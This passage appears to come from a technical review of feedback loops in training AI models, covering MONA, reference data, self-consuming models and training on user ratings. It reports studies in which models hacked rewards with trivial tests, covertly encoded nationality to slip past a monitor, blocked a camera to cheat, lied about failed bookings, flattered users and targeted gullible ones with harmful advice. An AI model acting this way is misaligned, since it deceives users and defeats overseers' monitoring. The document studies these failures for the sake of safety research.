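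They also reran the simulated news recommender. Population-based training now selected recommenders by a corrected score, for example one calculated as if users still had their original tastes. This slowed the change in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. With context swapping, tastes changed less at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later the recommenders became more accurate, showed the same topics more often, and changed users' tastes more.

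Even random recommendations shifted tastes somewhat in this simulation. A path-specific objective is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely cause harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be stable because they already withstand many competing influences, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

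Unlike setting γ to 0, the method also requires an estimate of what people would have been like under the default action. Experiments alone cannot identify the necessary causal effect over more than one step, so the developer has to simulate people or make further assumptions about them.

### Approval in place of later rewards

A purely myopic agent has no reason to take a useful first step that earns nothing by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose having an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

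r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later, made without observing what happens.

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired combination of steps that would not earn it separately. Their Theorem 3.1 states that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current situation, immediate reward and current approval, but not later situations or rewards. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them. The proof uses a causal diagram in which, under ordinary training, a path leads from an action through later situations to later rewards that count towards the objective. Those later rewards do not count in MONA,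 so the agent has no incentive to influence them or the situations that lead to them.

The theorem does not remove the incentive to manipulate the overseer's current judgement, and it covers only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs, and that a model with a persistent character might pursue long-term plans that its training never encouraged.

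#### Three experiments

In a programming task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. In ten runs, ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests. It earned a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that the researchers had withheld.

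In another task, the same kind of model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to covertly signal nationality through its wording. For example, it described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions were more accurate than was possible without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed the stated nationality, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model reached roughly the best accuracy possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality made no difference.

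In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points at every step. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the data that the researchers released. Ordinary training led to this cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the agent cheated in 0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

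#### What approval costs

MONA agents will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary ones. This is an advantage if the measurement is flawed, as in the programming task, but a loss if it is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with Move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Leading players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who could not see its value in advance would not have approved it.

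MONA can still surpass its overseer to some extent. If approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent performs at least as well as the expert. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think monitoring and fixing bad behaviour is usually enough for them.

Approval must also not depend on the action's consequences. In another loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its text, because the fixed copy responded to that signal. If approval depends entirely on the actual outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

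Farquhar and colleagues object to the simulated hindsight that Liang and colleagues use against misleading advice. They argue that judging an action by its outcome may discourage a single flattering answer but makes multi-step reward hacking possible again. They prefer approval based on foresight, combined with better ways of judging individual answers.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer on the grid with classifiers trained to recognize intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and had barely learned the task, so its result is little evidence of whether a learned overseer prevents cheating. For comparison, Heath used the original agents' results from the released data instead of retraining them. Nobody appears to have published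 an independent replication of the two language-model experiments.

### Single answers and whole conversations

Training a chat assistant on ratings of single answers is already myopic if each answer counts as one step. Such training did not prevent the flattery of April 2025. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step.

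Myopia can favour flattery. In the earlier example, praise for a flawed plan was worth 0.8 at first and 0.3 once the pleasure had faded, while a correction was worth 0.6 throughout. If the user rates the advice on both occasions, the correction has the higher discounted total whenever γ is above two thirds, but the praise has the higher total when γ is 0. Raising γ therefore helps with the praise, whose undeserved reward comes at once, while the clip needs a lower γ because its undeserved reward comes later.

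Myopic objectives matter more when developers train assistants on whole conversations, and Farquhar and colleagues say that training horizons are getting longer. An assistant rewarded only by a rating at the end of a conversation could start by exaggerating how hard the user's problem is, so that a mediocre solution looks impressive three messages later. Ordinary training would credit the exaggeration with part of the final rating, while a myopic objective would reward it only if the exaggeration itself pleased the user.

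But a myopic objective also gives a question no credit for the better advice it leads to. If someone asks whether to open a café, immediate praise might score 0.8, while asking about their savings might score 0.4 because the user wanted an answer. Under MONA, a reviewer who expects the question to lead to better advice could add 0.5, raising its score to 0.9. The reviewer would have to set this bonus without seeing how the user rated the final advice. The developer would also need reviewers who can recognize a good question, and those reviewers could be fooled by one that only sounds thoughtful.

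Memory raises the same problem across conversations. Saving a note brings no reward until the assistant uses it, so a myopic objective gives the assistant no reason to save either "allergic to nuts" or "responds well to compliments". A reviewer could approve the note about the allergy and reject the one about compliments. The assistant could still learn about the user in other ways, such as from earlier messages in a long conversation.

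A developer that trains on retention could lose the benefit of myopia without noticing. For example, it might record whether each user returns within a month and attach the result to the original answer as an immediate reward. Even with γ set to 0, training would then reward the assistant for anything in the answer that brings people back, including dependence. Farquhar and colleagues warn against this kind of outcome-based approval.

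Even ratings of single answers can produce the confusion that affected Q-learning, because a rating also depends on earlier answers. In the earlier example, users whose assistant had praised 90% of their plans for a year gave a thumbs-up to 8% of praise and 3% of corrections. Suppose a second group of the same size has used a candid version, which corrects 90% of plans and praises the rest. These users still rate answers as new users do, giving a thumbs-up to 5% of praise and 6% of corrections. In the combined ratings, praise gets a thumbs-up 7.7% of the time and corrections 5.7%. A reward model without access to each user's history would learn to score praise higher, although part of praise's advantage comes from a year of earlier praise.

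### Choosing between versions as an outer loop

Population-based training copies the learners with the best results and discards those with the worst. A developer does something similar when it tests several versions of an assistant on users, releases the one with the best usage figures and starts the next version from it. Each version may have been trained only on ratings of single answers. But if one of them makes users more dependent during the test, and dependence increases usage, the developer will tend to choose it. The later benefits of influencing users then affect which version the developer keeps, even though no version received credit for them during training.

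This is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it on chat assistants. Most developers probably apply much weaker selection pressure than population-based training does. Suppose the share of users who return the next month varies between candidate versions with a standard deviation of one percentage point, entirely because some versions make users more dependent. Choosing the better of two adds 0.56 points on average. Five releases would add 2.8 points if each new pair varied by the same amount around the previous winner. Choosing the best of 20 for each of those releases would add 9.3 points. Developers can also read the answers and reject a version despite excellent usage figures, whereas population-based training responds only to the score.

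A three-day test mostly measures how people react to a version before it has had time to change them. A six-month test can show that flattery has stopped working, but it also gives users time to become dependent, which can raise the score. So although long tests help a developer discover late harms, they can strengthen the outer loop if the developer selects the version with the highest retention.

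Context swapping would move users between candidate versions every day so that no version benefited from its own earlier influence. With a chat assistant, this would disrupt conversations that continue across days, and the versions would receive users with increasingly different histories, as in the simulated news recommender. It would also hide a version's long-term benefits.

A developer could instead adapt the corrected score used with path-specific objectives, which measures how a recommender would perform if users still had their original tastes. After a long test, the developer would give each version to new users and compare their reactions. Making the test users dependent on a version would not improve its score with the new users. New users could still prefer flattery from the first answer, and the developer would have to detect that another way.

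## Fixed reference data in feedback-based training

Testing on new users helps a developer choose between finished versions, but only after training has shaped them. During training, the developer can tie the model to something that users' ratings did not shape, for example by keeping *reference data* in the training mix. This is data collected independently of the current model, such as human-written text or experts' answers.

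### The anchors in InstructGPT

In 2022 OpenAI used three ties of this kind, or anchors, to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an objective that training maximizes:

E[r(x, y) − κ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] + ρ E[log π(z)].

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer the model π writes, and π₀ is a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. z is a passage from the pretraining text, and κ and ρ set the strength of the second and third terms.

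The reward r(x, y) comes from a reward model trained to predict how about 40 contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. The contractors judged the answers independently, and customers' own reactions did not count. But the contractors ranked the models' own answers, so the models still influenced what the contractors saw.

The term with κ is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. An answer ten times as likely as it was under π₀ gets a penalty of 2.3κ. The last term adds reference examples to the training mix by rewarding the model for predicting ordinary text.

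OpenAI added the penalty to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, and the pretraining text to reverse a loss of performance on public language benchmarks. OpenAI did not introduce either term to damp a deployment loop. Adding the text made little difference to which answers the contractors preferred.

A KL penalty damps the loop across releases only if π₀ stays the same. In the earlier example from Shapira and colleagues, training with κ at 1 raises endorsements of false beliefs from 20% to 40% of answers. A second release trained with the same reward and the same π₀ also ends at 40%. But if the developer uses each release as π₀ for the next, the rate climbs to 40%, 65%, 83%, 93% and 97% over five releases, because each penalty limits only the change from the previous release.

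### Real text among generated text

The effect of reference examples is easiest to calculate for a model that trains partly on its own output. Let P* be the distribution of the next token in human-written text, P(t) the model's distribution after t rounds, and λ the share of the training data that the model generated. With unlimited data, the next model reproduces the mixture exactly, so Hardt writes

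P(t+1) = (1 − λ)P* + λP(t).

This is the earlier retraining recursion with a feedback gain of λ and a fixed point of P*. Each round multiplies the distance from human text by λ, so a fraction λ^t of the distance remains after t rounds. If the model generates 90% of the data, 12% of the distance remains after 20 rounds. The gain can't exceed 1 because λ is the share of the data that the model generates.

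The share of real data can shrink over time, but not too quickly. If it starts at 10% and halves every round, 81% of the original distance never goes away.

The calculation changes if the developer keeps all the old data. Suppose each round adds 10% real text and 90% generated text to a growing pool. The current model already matches the pool, so its own new text doesn't change it. Only the new real text does, and each batch is a smaller fraction of the pool than the last. Hardt shows that the distance then falls only polynomially, in this case roughly as t^(−0.1). If the first pool was as large as one round's additions, 77% of the distance remains after 20 rounds, and reducing it to 12% would take about two billion rounds.

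Keeping old data helps if the first pool was good. A model that starts from purely human text already matches P*, and in Hardt's formula, training on any amount of its own output doesn't move it away. By the same logic, if a developer keeps every old rating, ratings from users of a flattering version would lose their influence slowly.

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output degenerate, which they called *model collapse*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding generated data to it. Hardt's formula does not produce collapse, because it assumes unlimited data. When λ is 1, the model doesn't change. A finite sample, however, can miss rare things. A phrase with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 samples,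 and a model that trains only on those samples may never produce it again.

### A loop inside one stream of text

Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) studied a much faster version of this loop in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*. In *test-time training*, a language model updates some of its weights while it is in use, which lets it remember text that no longer fits in its context window. Luo and colleagues gave a model the opening of a book and had it continue for 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens. After each chunk, the model trained on what it had just written before writing the next.

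At intervals they measured how well the model predicted later passages of the real book, and compared it with the same model run without keeping the updates from its own text. Models with about 125M, 760M and 3B parameters ended up 3.01, 6.00 and 0.40 nats worse, respectively, when they kept those updates. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an increase of 3.01 nats means that the model with the updates typically gave the correct next token about a twentieth of the probability that it gave without them. The damage built up slowly, and the two versions performed about equally well early in the stream.

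The same thing happened when the researchers updated Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, with a standard training algorithm. At the higher of two learning rates, training on its own text made its predictions 1.23 nats worse, while training on real text made them 0.17 nats better. At the lower rate, the harm from its own text was too small to distinguish from zero.

To find the cause of the damage, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model write the text while a second copy trained on it. This removed 98.3% of the damage in the 125M model and 98.8% in the 760M model. The second copy still trained on machine-written text after every chunk, so nearly all the damage came from the model's influence on its own next training text rather than from machine-written text itself.

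The weights moved further from their starting values with the frozen writer than in the full loop, yet the damage was far smaller. Limiting how far a model moves is therefore not a reliable way to limit harm, though a KL penalty measures changes in the model's output, not its weights.

The degraded text was also given to models that had not written it. Having it in the context window raised the 125M model's error by 1.61 nats, and training on it added another 2.27. Some of the harm therefore persists in the weights after the text leaves the context window.

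Another experiment replaced some of the generated chunks with chunks of real text and kept every update. This test used the 125M model and a different set of books, so the damage without any real text was 1.19 nats instead of 3.01.

| Real chunks out of 105 | Longest run of generated chunks | Added error (nats) | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 1.19 | 100% |
| 5, evenly spaced | 17 | 1.03 | 87% |
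| 11, evenly spaced | 8 | 0.44 | 37% |
| 21, evenly spaced | 4 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 33, evenly spaced | 3 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 33, in bursts | 12 | 0.72 | 60% |

Five real chunks may have made no difference, since the confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap almost completely. Twenty-one real chunks worked nearly as well as 33, provided they were evenly spaced.

Hardt's mixture formula would not have predicted the result for bursts, because it multiplies the model-generated shares of all the rounds together, and their order doesn't change the product. In the experiment, the harm from keeping one more update grew from 0.006 nats early in the stream to 0.113 nats late in it, so one long run of self-training did more damage than several short runs. If the same holds for chat assistants, a developer should include reference data in every release rather than save it for an occasional correction.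 This recommendation extrapolates from small models writing continuations of books, with no users involved.

Luo and colleagues got better results when they used real text to test updates. Their method, *Settlement*, applies each update and keeps it only if the model then predicts a separate real passage at least as well as before. It rejected nearly all the updates from generated text. For the 125M model, it kept 22 of 936 and left the model only 0.07 nats worse than one that kept none. On a stream of real text, it kept 89 of 113 updates.

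Another test of Settlement used a more recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, in a simulation of household tasks. When the model trained on all its own actions, it could not complete any of 134 new tasks after two of the three runs. With Settlement, it completed between 88% and 94% of them. The method needs a check that the model can't influence, such as a printed book or a task that clearly succeeds or fails, so a user's thumbs-up would not work.

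### When users choose what the model learns from

In these experiments nobody judges the generated text. If users choose which outputs go into the next training set, each round also moves the model towards what they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes Ferbach and colleagues' result that such a model tends towards the output with the highest expected reward.

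*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' tastes change as well. In its model, a user picks one of several outputs and is more likely to pick one that suits their taste. The next model trains on a mixture of these picks and reference data, and users' tastes then move towards its average output. Without reference data, any item with a large enough head start becomes the only one the model produces, and users come to prefer it. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point.

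Suppose an assistant writes two answers to each request for business advice and praises the plan in 20% of its answers. When one answer praises the plan and the other doesn't, users pick the praise 60% of the time. If each new model trains only on users' picks, the rate of praise reaches 64% after ten rounds and 94% after 20, and keeps rising towards 100%. If experts who praise 20% of plans supply 10% of the training data in each round, the rate settles at 62%. If they supply half, it settles at 24%.

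The reference data stop the runaway growth, but users' preference for praise still pulls the result above the experts' 20%. If users get used to praise and start picking it 80% of the time, the half-and-half mixture settles at 33%.

The proof by Wei and colleagues needs far more reference data than this. They calculate that one round of selection can magnify a difference between two models by at most 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)), where τ measures how consistently users pick what suits them best. With τ at 1 this is about 139, so the proof guarantees a single outcome only if users' picks make up less than 0.7% of the training data. The bound is very cautious. If users picked at random, it would still require more than five sixths of the data to be reference data, while under Hardt's formula any fixed share would be enough.

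Real users also disagree with one another. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) identifies when the training mix must include a reference model to remain stable despite this disagreement.

### When users' ratings are the reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested reference data in a loop much closer to thumbs-based training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and then had it talk to the simulated users again.

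They created four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy:** a user describes a problem, such as gambling or violent anger, and wants encouragement to give in to it.
- **Booking:** a user asks for a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or tickets, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error.
- **Advice on a risky choice:** a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who try it enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
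- **Politics:** a user asks a question that reveals their political views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The model encouraged drug use and theft, claimed that failed bookings had gone through or tried to talk users out of booking, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. In one conversation, it endorsed a pharmacist's plan to pay for lottery tickets by selling medicine from work. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

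At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Since this is unrealistic for therapy, Williams and colleagues then made only some users *gameable*, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model was given notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

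The model learned to distinguish gameable users from others even when they differed only in preferring red to blue, and it did so faster than when the gameable users were described as gullible. In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart later in the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with other users.

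#### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding safety data to every round. They converted two public collections of human judgements about safe and unsafe answers, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into good and bad examples. This was not very effective, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training mix.

Adding safety data improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, although the model still gave harmful answers in the therapy conversations. The tests were poor at detecting this problem even before the safety data was added. The model that had learned to target 2% of users without any safety data scored about the same as the original model. A developer who relied on these scores could wrongly conclude that the safety data had worked.

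#### Filtering with a model judge

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale, with anything rated above 2 excluded. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly the best, and using the five-point scale together with the negative examples did not combine their benefits.

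In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model began talking users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge missed many of these answers, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline cases that remained.

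#### What reference examples leave unchanged

Real text works well against drift in generated text because it shows the model what it should have written. If the model gives a rare phrase too low a probability, training on real text that contains the phrase raises it. Safety data do not provide this kind of correction for an assistant that trains on ratings, because they mostly concern other situations. For example, a training example of refusing to help with a burglary does not show the assistant how to answer a lonely user who wants to hear that one more bet is fine.

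Suppose 75% of the training examples are safety data, the rest are rated conversations, and learning in one situation does not affect the other. Users in the rated conversations still give a thumbs-up to encouragement but not to honest advice. The model sees a quarter as many of these examples, so it takes about four times as long to learn to encourage users. It can do well on both kinds of data by refusing to help a burglar and encouraging a gambler. In practice, some caution probably carries over from the safety examples, but it was not enough in the therapy conversations.

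Filtering has a similar weakness. It removes some highly rated answers, and training then favours the highest-rated answers that remain. If the judge removes lies about bookings, discouraging the user from booking becomes the best remaining way to avoid a bad rating.

A reward model trained on independent judgements changes which answers earn a reward. GPT-4o's primary reward did this until, by OpenAI's account, the April 2025 changes weakened it. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on the average rater, but it can't identify the gullible ones. The protection is incomplete, since Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead raters about factual and programming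 questions.

The results of Williams and colleagues show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens. All their users were simulated, the booking tool always failed, and the researchers call the advice scenario unrealistic. The models date from 2024, so current assistants might resist this kind of training better or exploit it more skilfully. The finding about the 2% of users depends less on realism, since it requires only that a few users reward harmful answers and that the model can recognize them.

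### Choosing a reference and keeping it current

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes two ways reference data can become outdated. Old answers from a weaker model can teach a newer one to perform worse (*capability staleness*). Old answers may also follow rules that the developer has since changed (*specification staleness*).

The paper avoids both by having the current model write its own reference answers. The researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, such as what 2 + 2 is, and record the answer. They then ask the same question with a remark that the user likes a wrong option, and train the model to answer as it did before. The reference answers are as recent as the model but not independent of it. The method can teach an assistant to ignore a user's hint, but it can't correct one that has learned to praise every business plan, because it would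 give praise without the hint too.

New data from people may not be fully independent either. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which writing with an AI system changed people's tone, vocabulary and opinions, and made their work more alike. Text written before chat assistants existed is free of their influence but increasingly out of date. A developer could pay experts to write new answers without an assistant, but this is slow and expensive.

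Reference data also depends on someone's judgement of what a good answer is. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The fixed training judgements therefore reflected a different priority from the one OpenAI used to assess the result.

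Wei and colleagues developed an algorithm for choosing the reference data and its mixing share. The developer specifies how much variety the final output should have, and the algorithm searches for the cheapest combination that will preserve it. The developer must still decide what is worth preserving. Wei and colleagues tested the algorithm on small image generators and on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

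A strong anchor also holds back useful learning. Luo and colleagues found that resetting the weights every eight chunks removed 94% of the damage from self-training, but kept only 44% of the benefit of training on real text. The KL penalty has the same drawback. With κ at 1, it limits endorsements of false beliefs to 40%. If the assistant initially asks a useful follow-up question in 20% of its answers, and asking earns one unit more reward, the penalty limits that rate to 40% as well. Raising κ to 4 would limit both rates to 24%.

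The penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose avoids some of this drawback, because it restrains only one behaviour and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. The assistant can still learn to ask the follow-up question. The penalty works only for a fault that the developer has already identified and can recognise in an answer. It would have been hard to apply to the conversations in which the model talked users out of booking, because even a judge with access to the tool's errors often failed to recognise the behaviour as harmful.

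## How the techniques combine and conflict in one rating-trained assistant

A developer can use several of these techniques on one assistant, but some of them interfere with each other. In a simple model, let f be the *agreement premium*, the extra reward that training gives an answer for agreeing with the user instead of being candid. After each release the developer trains on new ratings, and the premium becomes

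f(t+1) = (1 − w)(b + c + βf(t)) + wr.

Here b is users' own taste for agreement, c is the part added by an incentive to influence them, and β is the feedback gain, as in Hardt's recursion. Reference data make up a share w of the training mix and have an agreement premium of r.

All values below are invented. Suppose b is 0.2, c is 0.1 and β is 0.8, and the developer uses no reference data. If the assistant starts with no premium, its premium is 0.3 after the first release and about 1.0 after the fifth, and it eventually settles at 1.5. The last column of the table uses Shapira and colleagues' formula to convert each premium into behaviour, assuming a starting model that endorses 20% of false beliefs and a training pressure of 1.

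| Technique | Changed values | Settled premium | False beliefs endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.50 | 53% |
| Exploration, or off-policy weighting at best | β = 0.5 | 0.60 | 31% |
| Ratings only from people not yet influenced | β = 0, c = 0 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Myopic objective | c = 0 | 1.00 | 40% |
| Reference data | w = 0.3, r = 0 | 0.48 | 29% |
| Late outcome that favours candour | b = −0.1 | 0 | 20% |
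| Exploration, myopic objective and reference data | β = 0.5, c = 0, w = 0.3, r = 0 | 0.22 | 24% |

When r is 0, the settled premium equals the source, b + c, times an amplifier, (1 − w)/(1 − (1 − w)β). With no techniques applied, the source is 0.3 and the amplifier is 5.

Suppose 0.3 of the 0.8 gain arises because the assistant seldom gives candid answers and so seldom learns how users would rate them. The other 0.5 comes from users who have grown used to agreement. Exploration can remove only the 0.3, which lowers the amplifier to 2, because these users will still reward agreement when the assistant randomizes its answers.

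Ratings from people the assistant has not influenced remove the whole gain and the incentive, leaving only b, which is 0.2. This assumes that the assistant can't win a newcomer over within a single answer. b may also depend on whether people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who do so reward agreement more, because they often share the mistake in the prompt. If so, newcomers rating their own conversations would have a higher b than paid raters judging answers to strangers' prompts.

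A myopic objective sets c to 0 but leaves the amplifier at 5, so users' own taste still produces a premium of 1.0. Assuming that c falls to exactly 0 is also optimistic. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that repeated retraining and tuning may push even a system with short-term objectives towards long-term manipulation.

At a share of 30%, reference data lower the source from 0.3 to 0.21 and the gain from 0.8 to 0.56. If the experts who wrote them liked agreement as much as users do (r = 0.2), the premium would settle at 0.61 instead of 0.48. The formula also assumes that the reference data cover the situations that users rate, but the safety data that Williams and colleagues added did not.

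The late outcome changes the source. It gives a premium of 0 only because b, at −0.1, happens to cancel the incentive of 0.1. If b were −0.05, the premium would be 0.25. Recovery is also slow because the gain is still 0.8. An assistant that starts with a premium of 1.5 would still have a premium of 0.49 after five releases. Adding exploration would reduce that to 0.05, so damping is useful even when a better outcome measure has corrected the source.

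The effects of different techniques overlap. Used alone, exploration lowers the premium by 0.90, a myopic objective by 0.50 and reference data by 1.02, which adds up to more than the whole premium. Once exploration and reference data have brought the amplifier down to 1.08, the myopic objective lowers the premium by only another 0.11. If the developer also adds the late outcome, the premium becomes −0.11, which slightly favours candour.

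If the reference data is neutral, damping can shrink the premium but can't change its sign, which depends on b + c. Correcting the source is also not enough if the gain is above 1, because an existing premium would keep growing even if b and c were both 0.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same b for every prompt, but real reward models score agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added pressure from a mistaken user, and had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user for each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

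On the other prompts, the loop may be amplifying candour. Suppose b is −0.3 on these prompts and c is still 0.1. The premium then settles at −1.0, and exploration weakens it to −0.4. A developer who lowers the gain everywhere therefore also reduces the reward for candour where users already value it. These measurements concern factual questions, and the proportions could be quite different for business advice or companionship.

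The formula also treats b as fixed. If a year of praise permanently changes what users like, b rises, and lowering the gain later will not bring it back down. The formula leaves out the drawbacks of each technique, and the possibility that a technique improves one of the numbers but makes another worse.

### Late outcomes and the incentive to influence

Suppose the developer waits for a late outcome, which lowers b to −0.1, and gives the assistant credit for everything that happens in the meantime. The assistant can now also earn reward by gradually changing the user. If this raises c from 0.1 to 0.2, the premium goes back up from 0 to 0.5.

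Optimizing over a longer horizon can remove one incentive and create another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which reduces users' trust later. But in another of their examples, a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The recommender loses 100 points for the first conspiracy video, because Bob dislikes it, but gains 100 for each later one, so influencing him yields a net gain over three or more steps.

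They prove a more general result for a simplified user who has two possible sets of tastes and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system's long-run average reward is higher after the user's tastes change than the best it could earn without the change, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

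Who judges the late outcome also matters. If Bob rates the first video after he has become a believer, he rates it highly, so even a horizon of one step rewards the manipulation. Asking users months later whether an assistant's advice was good has the same weakness, because the assistant has had months to change their standards. A business's earnings are harder to influence in this way.

Judging everything by a user's original wishes is not a complete solution either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Training an assistant on ratings from people who have not yet used it could similarly make it serve wishes that its users later have good reason to abandon.

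The evidence that longer credit horizons raise c in chat assistants is weak. Williams and colleagues found that horizons of up to ten steps did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. The increase in c from 0.1 to 0.2 is therefore a plausible risk, but their experiment did not demonstrate it.

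If the developer could use the late outcome without creating any incentive for influence, b would be −0.1, c would be 0, and the premium would settle at −0.5. MONA attempts something like this by replacing the later rewards with an overseer's foresight.

The recommender method Short Horizon Policy Iteration uses logged behaviour for the same purpose. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats monthly usage as the product of reward per recommendation, recommendations per session and sessions per month. Suppose a recommender earns 0.5 per recommendation, with 20 recommendations a session and 10 sessions a month, for a total of 100. Clickbait might raise the reward to 0.6 but cut the sessions to 7, lowering the total to 84. The method estimates from old logs how recommendations affect the number of sessions. It then trains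 over one session at a time, with a bonus at the end for expected future visits.

This makes a long-term goal easier to learn and combines off-policy data with a short horizon. But the bonus rewards return visits, so in a chat assistant it would have the same problem as training on retention.

### Exploration and off-policy weighting

Exploration and off-policy weighting both reduce the selection part of the gain. Either one alone lowers the premium by 0.9, from 1.5 to 0.6. If exploration has already removed all 0.3 of the selection part, weighting has nothing left to correct, and the premium stays at 0.6. Adding the two reductions together would give a premium of −0.3, which is impossible here because the source is still positive.

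Randomization and weighting help each other when neither is enough alone. Suppose the developer randomizes the choice between praise and criticism in 10% of conversations. If it pools all the ratings without weighting them, the selection part falls from 0.3 to 0.27, and the premium settles at 1.3. If it also weights the ratings perfectly, it can use the same random conversations to remove the selection part and bring the premium down to 0.6.

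Weighting also needs the overlap that exploration provides, and the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) notes that off-policy evaluation suffers when the logs come from a biased policy. *Epsilon non-Greedy* (2023) points out that methods that correct biased logs often then recommend whatever has the highest predicted reward, without considering how this affects the next training set. A developer that corrected its current ratings this way could still have no candid answers to learn from in the next round.

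Exploration may also strengthen the incentive to influence, because an assistant that tries more kinds of answers has more chances to discover a manipulative one. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective with optimizers that explore better, but they did not test this. In the example, c would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.55 to cancel the whole benefit of exploration. A much smaller increase could still matter if it mainly affected vulnerable users.

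### Exploration under an anchor

Language models often depend on their own randomness for exploration. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) calls this passive exploration. When exploration is passive, an anchor that keeps the assistant close to an earlier model also limits which answers people can compare.

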